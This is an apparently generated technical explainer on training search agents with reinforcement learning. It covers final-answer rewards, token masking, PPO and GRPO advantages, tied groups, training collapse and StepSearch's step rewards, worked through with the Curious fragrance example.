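# Step-by-step rewards for training search agents with reinforcement learning

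## How a search agent is trained from the correctness of its final answer

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning, issuing search queries and reading the results. The facts stored in a model's weights are incomplete and go out of date. Searching once, with the question as the query, often misses documents needed to answer harder questions, so a search agent decides what to look up and when to stop. Engineers can train the model to imitate worked examples of good searching, but collecting them takes a lot of human labour. Since early 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

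The simplest way to train a search agent with reinforcement learning is to score it only on whether its final answer is correct. Methods that also reward individual searches change how the score is calculated but keep most of the training procedure.

### One question through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a trained agent's complete attempt to find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. This is a multi-hop question, which requires combining facts from several documents. One document names the singer and another gives the birthplace. A comparison model, trained the same way but without a search engine, guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent's attempt is shown below.

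| Part of the attempt | Source of the tokens | Counted in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: the singer has to be identified first | Model | Yes |
| Query: Curious fragrance information | Model | Yes |
| Passage: Curious is a fragrance by Britney Spears for Elizabeth Arden | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning, then query: Britney Spears birthplace | Model | Yes |
| Passage: Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
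| Reasoning, then query: McComb, Mississippi location | Model | Yes |
| Passage: McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning, then answer: McComb, Mississippi | Model | Yes |

A complete attempt like this, from the first reasoning to the final answer, is a rollout, and one round of reasoning, query and results is a step. The prompt tells the model to put each query between search tags and the answer between answer tags. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it writes the closing search tag, the surrounding program stops generation, sends the query to the search engine, adds the results to the text between their own tags, and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a stock sentence telling it to rethink. In Search-R1, the search engine returns three passages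 per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model gets at most four such actions.

The third search in the example added nothing, since the second passage already gave both the city and the state. Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model verifying its conclusion, though one could just as easily call it wasteful.

### Masking the retrieved text

Reinforcement learning for language models normally computes its loss over every token in the rollout. For a search agent, that would include the retrieved passages, so training on a successful rollout would push the model towards reproducing Wikipedia text it didn't write. Search-R1 therefore gives each token $y_t$ an indicator $I(y_t)$, equal to 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine, and computes the loss only over tokens marked 1. The passages stay in the context, so they still influence what the model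 writes next.

The mask raises accuracy considerably. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and average accuracy over seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without. The smaller model did slightly worse with the mask on two of the seven sets, but it scored around 0.10 or lower on both with or without the mask, so these differences matter little. Masking has become standard practice. For example, *CriticSearch* (2025), a later method that assigns credit to individual steps, starts from the same masked loss.

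### Scoring the answer

The final-answer reward in Search-R1 is exact match, which gives one point for an answer identical to the reference answer and nothing otherwise:

$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}},a_{\text{gold}})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_{\text{pred}}=a_{\text{gold}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the rollout, $a_{\text{pred}}$ the answer extracted from it and $a_{\text{gold}}$ the reference. The usual definition comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. Under this definition, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are removed before the comparison, and an answer is correct if it matches any of several reference answers.

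The same work defines a softer score, word-level F1. Let $c$ be the number of words that the two answers share. Precision is $P=c/|a_{\text{pred}}|$, the share of the predicted words that are in the reference, and recall is $R=c/|a_{\text{gold}}|$, the share of the reference words that the prediction contains. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the fragrance question, an agent that answers only "McComb" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3 while its exact match is 0. "McComb, Mississippi, United States" gets the same two scores, although it is correct. Exact match also penalizes people for small differences in wording. On SQuAD, one person's answers scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 against other people's. The mismatches were mostly due to inessential words that some people included and others left out.

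### From a score to an update

Neither score tells the model directly how to change. Exact match has no slope to follow, and one cannot differentiate through a search engine. Policy-gradient methods get round this by using only the probabilities that the model itself assigned to its tokens. They treat the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule with parameters $\theta$ that gives each possible next token a probability given the text so far, and they change the parameters in the direction

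$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable in its context. It is multiplied by the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Subtracting the expected score as a baseline removes much of the noise from the update, because a score of 1 on a question the model nearly always gets right provides little information.

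When a long rollout receives only a single score at the end, the training algorithm has to assign credit for that score to individual tokens. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe this as the credit assignment problem, which arises when there is a long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. PPO and GRPO, the two dominant algorithms in work on search agents, handle the problem differently because they get their baselines from different sources.

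### PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its first idea concerns reuse of data. Generating rollouts is slow, so one would like to make several updates from each batch, but after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO tracks the drift with a probability ratio,

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

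which starts at 1 and rises as the updated model comes to favour the token. With the search mask included, the objective to maximise is

$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big)\Bigg].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the value in Search-R1, the objective stops growing once the ratio rises above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for a token with a negative one. Moving the probability further in that direction brings no gain. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it still penalises movement in the wrong direction. If a token with a positive advantage has become half as probable, the minimum is the unclipped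 term, and the update can raise the probability again. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but puts no hard bound on it. In the 2017 experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 stood for a random policy and 1 for the best result, the version with no clipping or other penalty averaged −0.39 and the version with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82.

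PPO's second ingredient is the baseline. Alongside the policy it trains a value model, usually a network of similar size, whose output $V(s_t)$ predicts the reward still to come given $s_t$, the question and all the text so far. Generalised advantage estimation turns these predictions into advantages:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

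Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected reward rose or fell at token $t$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later $\delta$ terms. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which has little noise but inherits every mistake of the value model. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the total reward received minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisier but right on average even if the value model is poor.

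Search-R1 sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so with a final-answer reward $R$ the advantage of a token is $R-V(s_t)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value model gives the fragrance rollout a 0.3 chance of success at the start, 0.5 once Spears's name has appeared and 0.9 once the birthplace has. The answer is right, so $R=1$, and the three queries get advantages of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. If each step instead counts as a single action, $\lambda$ is 0 and the redundant third search leaves the estimate at 0.9, each search's advantage is the change in the estimate that it brought. The three searches then get 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and the final answer gets the remaining 0.1. PPO can thus give different parts of one rollout different advantages, but their accuracy depends on the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, warns that a reward on the last token alone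 may make it difficult to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization drops the value model. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy, scores them all, and uses the group's average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward, less the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

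The rest of the objective is close to PPO's:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_{i,t})}\sum_{t:\,I(y_{i,t})=1}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Bigg].$$

The last term, a KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before training, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. PPO for language models commonly includes the same penalty in the reward at each token. GRPO removes it from the reward so that the advantage depends only on the scores.

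Suppose four rollouts of the fragrance question earn exact-match rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to $0.5625+3\times0.0625=0.75$, and dividing by three and taking the root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are therefore

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.5}=1.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.25}{0.5}=-0.5\ \text{ for each of the other three.}$$

(Code that divides by four instead of three gets about 1.73 and −0.58.) Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's number. If the successful rollout is the one traced above, its two useful queries, redundant third query and answer all get 1.5. If one of the failed rollouts also found Spears on its first search but then gave the wrong town, its good first query gets −0.5.

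The size of the advantage depends on how rare success was in the group. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the three correct rollouts get 0.5 each and the failure gets −1.5. A tied group, in which all four rewards are equal, gives no learning signal. The objective averages over the tokens the model wrote in each rollout, so each token in a rollout with 300 such tokens gets a third of the weight it would get in a rollout with 100.

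GRPO is attractive mostly for practical reasons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it keeps two sets of weights in memory, the policy and the reference, while PPO also needs the value model. In exchange, GRPO needs more samples per question. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question on mathematics problems, while the search agents described here use 5, presumably because a rollout with live searches takes more resources. Papers also use the name GRPO for different versions of the method. For instance, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL term, and CriticSearch's formula does not divide by length. DeepSeekMath also described a variant that scores each reasoning step, which raises the question of which tokens each score should apply to.

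### The question sets

Nearly all the experiments on these agents draw on seven sets of questions with short answers, four of them multi-hop.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. Some questions require first identifying a bridge entity, such as Britney Spears in the fragrance question, and others compare two things, such as the nationalities of two bands. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. In later sections, "gold evidence" means documents or facts that, like these sentences, are known in advance to be needed for the answer.

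*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset that combines Wikipedia text with the Wikidata database. Its questions are generated using templates and logical rules, and each comes with the chain of facts that leads to the answer.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chains single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding the place of death (Belfast), the part of the United Kingdom it is in (Northern Ireland) and the currency there (pound sterling). Trivedi and colleagues built the dataset in response to a weakness in HotpotQA, where a model can often answer the last part of a question without working out the first. They kept only chains in which a strong model failed on a later question when they removed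 the answer to the earlier one. MuSiQue is usually the hardest of the four datasets, and the one where a correct answer is the best evidence that the agent searched properly.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions that a popular search engine failed to answer correctly. Each question accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the score, so small differences on Bamboogle deserve little weight.

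Most questions in the other three datasets need a single lookup. Natural Questions pairs each question with a Wikipedia page, a paragraph from that page and a short answer. TriviaQA collects existing trivia questions and answers, with documents retrieved afterwards. PopQA also contains factual questions, and Jin and colleagues group it with the other two as general question answering.

### Search-R1 and ReSearch

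Search-R1 trained open-weight Qwen2.5 models on the combined training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with exact match as the only reward. It used both "base" models, which have had only general pretraining, and "instruct" models, which have also been trained to follow instructions. The best 7-billion-parameter agent reached an average exact match of 0.431 over the seven sets. Qwen2.5 scored 0.304 when given one round of search results along with the question, and 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. During training the agent also learned to search more often, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

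Training helped small base models less. The 3-billion-parameter base agent trained with PPO learned very little about chaining searches. It scored 0.049 on MuSiQue and 0.088 on Bamboogle, barely above the 0.047 and 0.080 that one round of retrieval achieved with no training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, developed a similar system with GRPO, also masking the search results. They trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 19,938 questions, all from MuSiQue, and used a more lenient reward. A rollout receives the F1 of its answer if that is above zero, 0.1 if the answer is entirely wrong but the format is right, and 0 otherwise. The 7-billion-parameter instruct agent scored 22.3% exact match on MuSiQue, compared with 8.7% for the best prompting method using a model of the same size. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it had not trained on, it scored 47.6%, compared with 27.9%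 for prompting. Exact match probably understates these agents' accuracy. When a second language model judged whether the answers meant the same as the reference, the HotpotQA score rose from 43.5% to 63.6%.

A final-answer reward can lead an agent to correct its own queries, as in one rollout recorded during ReSearch training. The agent needed the country of a politician named Martín Ramírez Pech, but its first query returned pages about a different Martín Ramírez. It wrote that it had made a mistake, searched again with the words "political party" added, concluded that the country was Mexico, and found the right election winner. Nobody had given it examples of correcting a query. However, the GRPO update gives the failed query the same advantage as the one that replaced it.

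Methods with step rewards usually start from these two systems and use them as baselines. The strength of these baselines depends on details unrelated to steps. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, added a format reward to Search-R1. A wrong answer in the correct format earned $\lambda_f$ (0.2 or 0.4, depending on model size), and a right answer in the wrong format earned $1-\lambda_f$. The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets.

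| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format reward | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

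The format reward helped in eight of the twelve comparisons, so the follow-up overstates the improvement by calling it consistent. The largest gain was on Bamboogle, where the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO went from 0.088 to 0.323. Much of that model's earlier failure probably came from not using the search tags properly.

In the Search-R1 experiments, GRPO learned faster than PPO, whose value model needs time to warm up, but GRPO's reward collapsed after many training steps while PPO's stayed stable. Larger groups made the collapse worse. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, GRPO averaged 0.350 with groups of five, 0.363 with groups of three, and 0.410 with single rollouts, where there is no comparison within a group and GRPO reduces to the older REINFORCE algorithm. A step-reward method that beats a GRPO baseline of 0.350 by five points, reaching 0.400, therefore still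 scores below single rollouts trained with the final-answer reward alone.

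## What a final-answer reward cannot tell the agent

A final-answer reward reduces a rollout to one number. The training algorithm cannot distinguish two rollouts with the same reward, and GRPO also gives every step within a rollout the same credit. Nearly all measurements of these problems come from training with GRPO.

### Tied groups

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of every GRPO advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero. Either way, the reward contributes nothing to the update. If four rollouts of the fragrance question all end with the wrong town, the model learns nothing from them, even if three found Britney Spears and the fourth found nothing.

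The frequency of ties depends on how hard the questions are for the model. If it answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ rollouts tie under exact match is

$$P(\text{tie})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If each rollout answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that five rollouts all get the same reward is 6% for $p=0.5$, but 59% for $p=0.1$ or $p=0.9$. Using sixteen rollouts lowers the 59% to about 19%, but takes more than three times as many searches.

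Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, tracked the share of tied groups while training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They report that ties affected a substantial portion of training, especially for the smaller model. When they added a reward for searches that make the correct answer more probable, average F1 rose by 16.6 points for the smaller model (from 32.3 to 48.9) and by 8.3 for the larger one (from 51.9 to 60.2). They attribute the smaller model's larger gain to ties. That is plausible, but the smaller model also started much lower, and the extra reward also changes the update in groups that were not tied.

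In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), many questions were hard enough that, for most of training, 25–30% of the groups of five answers contained none with an F1 of 0.7 or more. The share was higher at the start. Because the reward was F1, some of these groups still had unequal scores, and the update then favoured whichever poor answer shared the most words with the reference. Under exact match, all of these groups would tie at zero, and groups with five correct answers would also tie.

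### Good searches in failed rollouts

When a group has mixed results, GRPO does produce an update, but it pushes every step of a rollout in the same direction. Wu and colleagues estimated how often this punishes a good search. They had no labels for individual steps, so they pooled the documents that the best correct rollouts in each group had retrieved. They counted a punished step as likely correct if every document it returned was in that pool. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the punished steps met this test. The share was higher for early searches, probably because more can go wrong after them.

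A search that shares documents with a correct rollout may not have helped, since correct rollouts retrieve useless documents too. Wu and colleagues therefore examined 100 steps that met the test and judged 89% of them helpful. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model given the same instructions, judged 83% helpful. Among steps with no documents in the pool, it judged 17% helpful. If these rates hold for the punished steps, at least 46% of them were helpful, so the original estimate is about right or slightly low.

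Wu and colleagues did not count the opposite error, in which a useless search, such as the redundant third query in the fragrance example, receives a reward because the rollout succeeded.

### When the total credit for searching is negative

These errors need not cancel out. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds up the credit assigned to tool calls across a group of rollouts. A tool call is the text a model writes to invoke an outside program, which for a search agent is a query with its tags. The paper divides each rollout into turns, each of which is either a step or the final answer. It analyzes a version of GRPO that counts each rollout's reward once per turn when computing the group mean and standard deviation.

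Let the successful rollouts in a group contain $M^+$ turns in total and the failed ones $M^-$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are

$$A^+=\sqrt{\frac{M^-}{M^+}},\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{M^+}{M^-}}.$$

Now let $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ be the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed rollouts. The successful rollouts contain $M^+\bar m^+$ such tokens and the failed ones $M^-\bar m^-$. Multiplying each count by its advantage, adding the two products and dividing by $N$, the number of tokens the model wrote in the group, gives

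$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{\sqrt{M^+M^-}}{N}\,\big(\bar m^+-\bar m^-\big).$$

The fraction is always positive, so the total credit on tool calls is negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. The proportion of successful rollouts affects the size of the total but not its sign.

Suppose three rollouts succeed after one 20-token query each, and a fourth fails after three such queries. Counting each answer as a turn, the successful rollouts have six turns in total and the failed one has four, so they average 10 and 15 tool-call tokens per turn. Their advantages are about 0.82 and −1.22. The successful rollouts have 60 tool-call tokens in total, as does the failed one, so the advantages summed over all 120 tokens come to about −24, even though three of the four rollouts were right. Failed rollouts can easily average more tool-call tokens per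 turn in search tasks. A rollout with $k$ searches and one answer has a query in $k/(k+1)$ of its turns, and this share grows with $k$, so failed rollouts only need to search more often with queries of similar length.

The condition differs slightly in other versions of GRPO. The released Search-R1 code computes the mean and standard deviation over whole rollouts and averages the loss over all tokens, so the sign depends on the number of tool-call tokens in each rollout. If the loss is first averaged within each rollout, as in the GRPO formula given earlier, the sign depends on the share of each rollout's tokens that belong to tool calls.

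Averaging over all tokens also gives long rollouts more weight. If rollout $i$ has $L_i$ tokens written by the model, and $c_i$ is its tool credit per token, this averaging changes the total credit, compared with weighting rollouts equally, by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L_i,\,c_i)}{\mathrm{mean}(L_i)}.$$

Giving longer rollouts more weight in the loss lowers total tool credit when those rollouts have less tool credit per token, which is common when failed rollouts run long. In a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with Python, total tool credit was negative in 404 of 500 batches. If the same rollouts had been weighted equally, it would have been negative in only 41. Most of the negative totals therefore came from the weighting, which engineers can change without adding step rewards.

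Failed rollouts are long partly because the model retries tool calls. At the end of that run, the model made another tool call 89.4% of the time when its first call had failed with an error or timeout, and 11.9% of the time when the first call had succeeded. The median length of further text was 2,048 tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. If the final answer is wrong, a retry gets a negative advantage even if it fixed the error.

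Over the same run, accuracy peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a model without tools. The model kept using Python, in 68% of rollouts before the peak and 72% after it, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%. The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), raises the advantages of tool-call tokens by a constant wherever their mean is negative. It also compares rollouts with and without tools, and has the model practise tool calls from earlier successful rollouts. TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.90% to 43.51% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 28.63% to 33.24% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing the constant lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.97 points, which is the most direct evidence that negative tool credit does harm.

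The experiments covered mathematics, coding and shopping on a simulated website, but not document search. The formulas apply to any tool, but the retry rates may not carry over to search. A Python call can fail with an error message, whereas a bad query usually still returns passages, which the agent has to recognize as irrelevant.

### Correct answers without the evidence

A final-answer reward also treats a remembered or guessed answer the same as one the agent looked up. To see how often this matters, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared the gold evidence for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these agents search. They found that 295,331 supporting documents were missing from that copy. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 had gold evidence that the agent could not retrieve.

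An agent trained with the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of these questions, just over half, correctly at least once. On the rest, every rollout failed, so the groups tied at zero and did no harm beyond wasting computation. For 831 of the 1,697, every rollout was right, so those groups tied too. The other 866 groups, nearly a tenth of the training set, had mixed results and did change the model. In many of them, a rollout may have succeeded only because the model recalled or guessed the answer, and GRPO then reinforced whatever queries came before it.

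Three methods that give credit to individual steps still had between 698 and 890 such mixed groups. Restoring the missing documents improved the trained agents, which suggests that the misleading updates, or the lost opportunities to learn, had harmed training.

The 1,697 questions are an approximate count of answers from memory. The count may include answers that did not come from memory, because some facts appear on Wikipedia pages that the annotators did not mark, and yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. It also leaves out answers from memory to questions whose evidence was available.

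Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's reasoning supports its correct answers. They took questions that both their own agent and a GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer the answer from the remaining reasoning. Gemini succeeded on 89.0% of questions overall for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO agent, but on only 76.1% of those from MuSiQue. Some of the failures may be harmless cases in which the agent read the answer in a passage without restating it.

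### Training collapse

Two research groups have linked the collapse of GRPO training, seen earlier with Search-R1, to the way GRPO punishes failed rollouts.

One explanation is lazy likelihood displacement, which *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) defined for GRPO. It occurs when training lowers the probability of a correct response $y^+$, or barely raises it:

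$$\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)+\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ a small non-negative constant. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, measured this in search agents. At several points in the training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they took 50 questions, sampled eight rollouts for each, and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and checked how the probability of the correct rollouts changed. Between iterations 120 and 140 it fell for more than half of the questions, although the purpose of the update is to raise it.

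Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four models that Deng and colleagues tried. They propose that this happens because failed and correct rollouts often begin alike. By step 140, about 60% of failed rollouts began with a search that returned documents matching those of a correct rollout. Lowering the probability of that first query in a failed rollout also lowers it in the correct ones. The effect is stronger when the model gives the failed rollout a low probability, so each decline makes the next one steeper. The probability of correct rollouts stayed flat at first, fell slowly from about step 60 while the reward was still rising, and dropped sharply after step 120, shortly before the collapse.

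Their remedy penalizes updates that lower the probability of a query or answer in a rollout whose advantage is zero or positive. It needs no step reward. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average exact match rose to 0.480, compared with 0.350 for Search-R1 with GRPO and 0.431 with PPO. Instability may therefore explain much of what looks like missing information about steps, and a step-reward method could owe part of its gain simply to preventing collapse.

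Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones through almost all of their GRPO training. The advantages in a group sum to zero if each rollout counts once, so the imbalance presumably arises because failed rollouts contain more searches or more tokens. Wu and colleagues counted a run as collapsed once its reward had come close to its peak and then stayed below 80% of it for five steps. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at step 40. The models' output turned into mixtures of letters and symbols, and later into endless repetition.

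Their method, CalibAdv, softens the punishment of each search according to $c_s$, the share of its documents that correct rollouts in the group also retrieved:

$$\tilde A_s=A_s\,(1-c_s)\quad\text{if }A_s<0.$$

A search that largely repeats an earlier one gets $c_s=0$, so the agent cannot avoid punishment by repeating a good query. CalibAdv also scales up the positive advantages on final answers until they balance the negative ones, and it excludes the fixed marker that opens each piece of reasoning from the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, average F1 was 49.15 with plain GRPO, 52.63 after excluding the marker, 56.25 after also softening the punishment, and 56.70 with all three changes. Excluding the marker was enough for training to complete the full run, but about 7% of outputs were still close to nonsense until the rebalancing eliminated them.

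Wu and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Deng and colleagues' remedy. It prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B, with an F1 of 54.70, but failed to produce a usable model from Qwen2.5-3B, although Deng and colleagues had reported large gains at that size.

Wu and colleagues also tried halving every negative advantage on a search, regardless of what the search had found. In their experiment, this scored 55.1, only 1.6 points lower than using information about which searches had found good documents. CalibAdv also cannot identify those searches when every rollout in a group fails, because it has no correct rollout to compare them with.

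## Scoring a search against known supporting documents

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list the documents or facts that support each answer. A step reward can use that list to give each search credit only if it finds a listed document, whether or not the final answer is right. Deciding what counts as finding a document is hard, because another page may state the same fact in different words.

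### Similarity to the gold documents

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) prepared about 19,000 MuSiQue questions for this kind of scoring. GPT-4o turned the single-hop parts of each question into a coherent series of sub-questions and answers, then wrote several search queries for each sub-question. The researchers ran the queries through several search tools, such as Google, Bing and an index of Wikipedia, and kept the queries that returned valid results from at least half of the tools. This left about 60,000 reference queries. One reward compares the retrieved documents with the gold documents after every search, and another compares the agent's queries with the reference queries at the end of the rollout.

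The document reward uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. The cosine similarity of two texts is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. For gold document $g_i$, search $t$ gets the similarity of the closest document it returned:

$$c_i^t=\max_j\,\cos\big(g_i,\,d_j^{\,t}\big).$$

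Let $m_i^{t-1}$ be the best similarity to $g_i$ that any earlier search reached, starting from 0. The gain of search $t$ is its average improvement on these records over the $n$ gold documents:

$$G^t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(c_i^t-m_i^{t-1},\,0\big).$$

The redundancy penalty $P^t$ is the share of the returned documents that an earlier search had already returned, and the step reward is $G^t-P^t$.

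Suppose a question has two gold documents, and the first search reaches similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 to them. Its gain is $(0.6+0.1)/2=0.35$. The second search reaches 0.5 and 0.7. Only the second document's similarity improves, by 0.6, so the gain is $0.6/2=0.30$. If one of the second search's three results is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and the reward is about −0.03.

The second search found most of what was missing but still scored below zero, because the penalty can reach 1 for every search while the gains in a whole rollout add up to at most 1. Finding one gold document adds at most $1/n$, and one repeat among three results subtracts $1/3$. So on a question with three or more gold documents, a search that finds one of them and repeats one old page cannot score above zero unless it also gets closer to another gold document. A negative score does not by itself make the query less probable,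 because PPO also counts later rewards, including the one for the answer.

The penalty does catch the redundant searches it was designed for. Early in training, one agent had to find who publishes the Quarterly named after the state that contains the Eastwood Park Historic District. Its first search returned the district's page, which places the district in Minot, North Dakota. The agent then searched for the district's location and got two of the same three pages back, for a penalty of 0.67. However, a search that returns three new but useless pages is not penalized. If the third search in the fragrance example had returned only new pages, it would have scored about zero.

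The keyword reward takes each of the $M$ sub-questions, finds the best word-level F1 between any of its reference queries $k_{ij}$ and any query $q_t$ that the agent issued, and averages the results:

$$r_{\text{key}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{j,\,t}\,F_1(q_t,k_{ij}).$$

The reward adds a multiple of this score to the F1 of the final answer. It is sensitive to how the agent phrases its query. If the reference query were "Britney Spears birthplace" and the agent wrote "where was Britney Spears born", the query's F1 would be only 0.5, although a search engine would probably return much the same pages.

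### How well StepSearch worked

The table compares the exact match scores of the full method to those of PPO and GRPO trained on answer F1 alone. All of them start from the same Qwen2.5 base models. The last column is the unweighted mean of the other four.

| Model and training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, with step and keyword rewards | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.467 | 0.362 |
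| 7B, PPO | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.198 | 0.432 | 0.322 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.351 | 0.266 | 0.202 | 0.400 | 0.305 |
| 3B, with step and keyword rewards | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.181 | 0.328 | 0.294 |
| 3B, PPO | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.114 | 0.224 | 0.213 |

The gains are large for the smaller model, but its baselines are weak. With the same model, Search-R1 plus a format reward, but no step rewards, scored 0.323 on Bamboogle, about the same as StepSearch. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the gain over PPO comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

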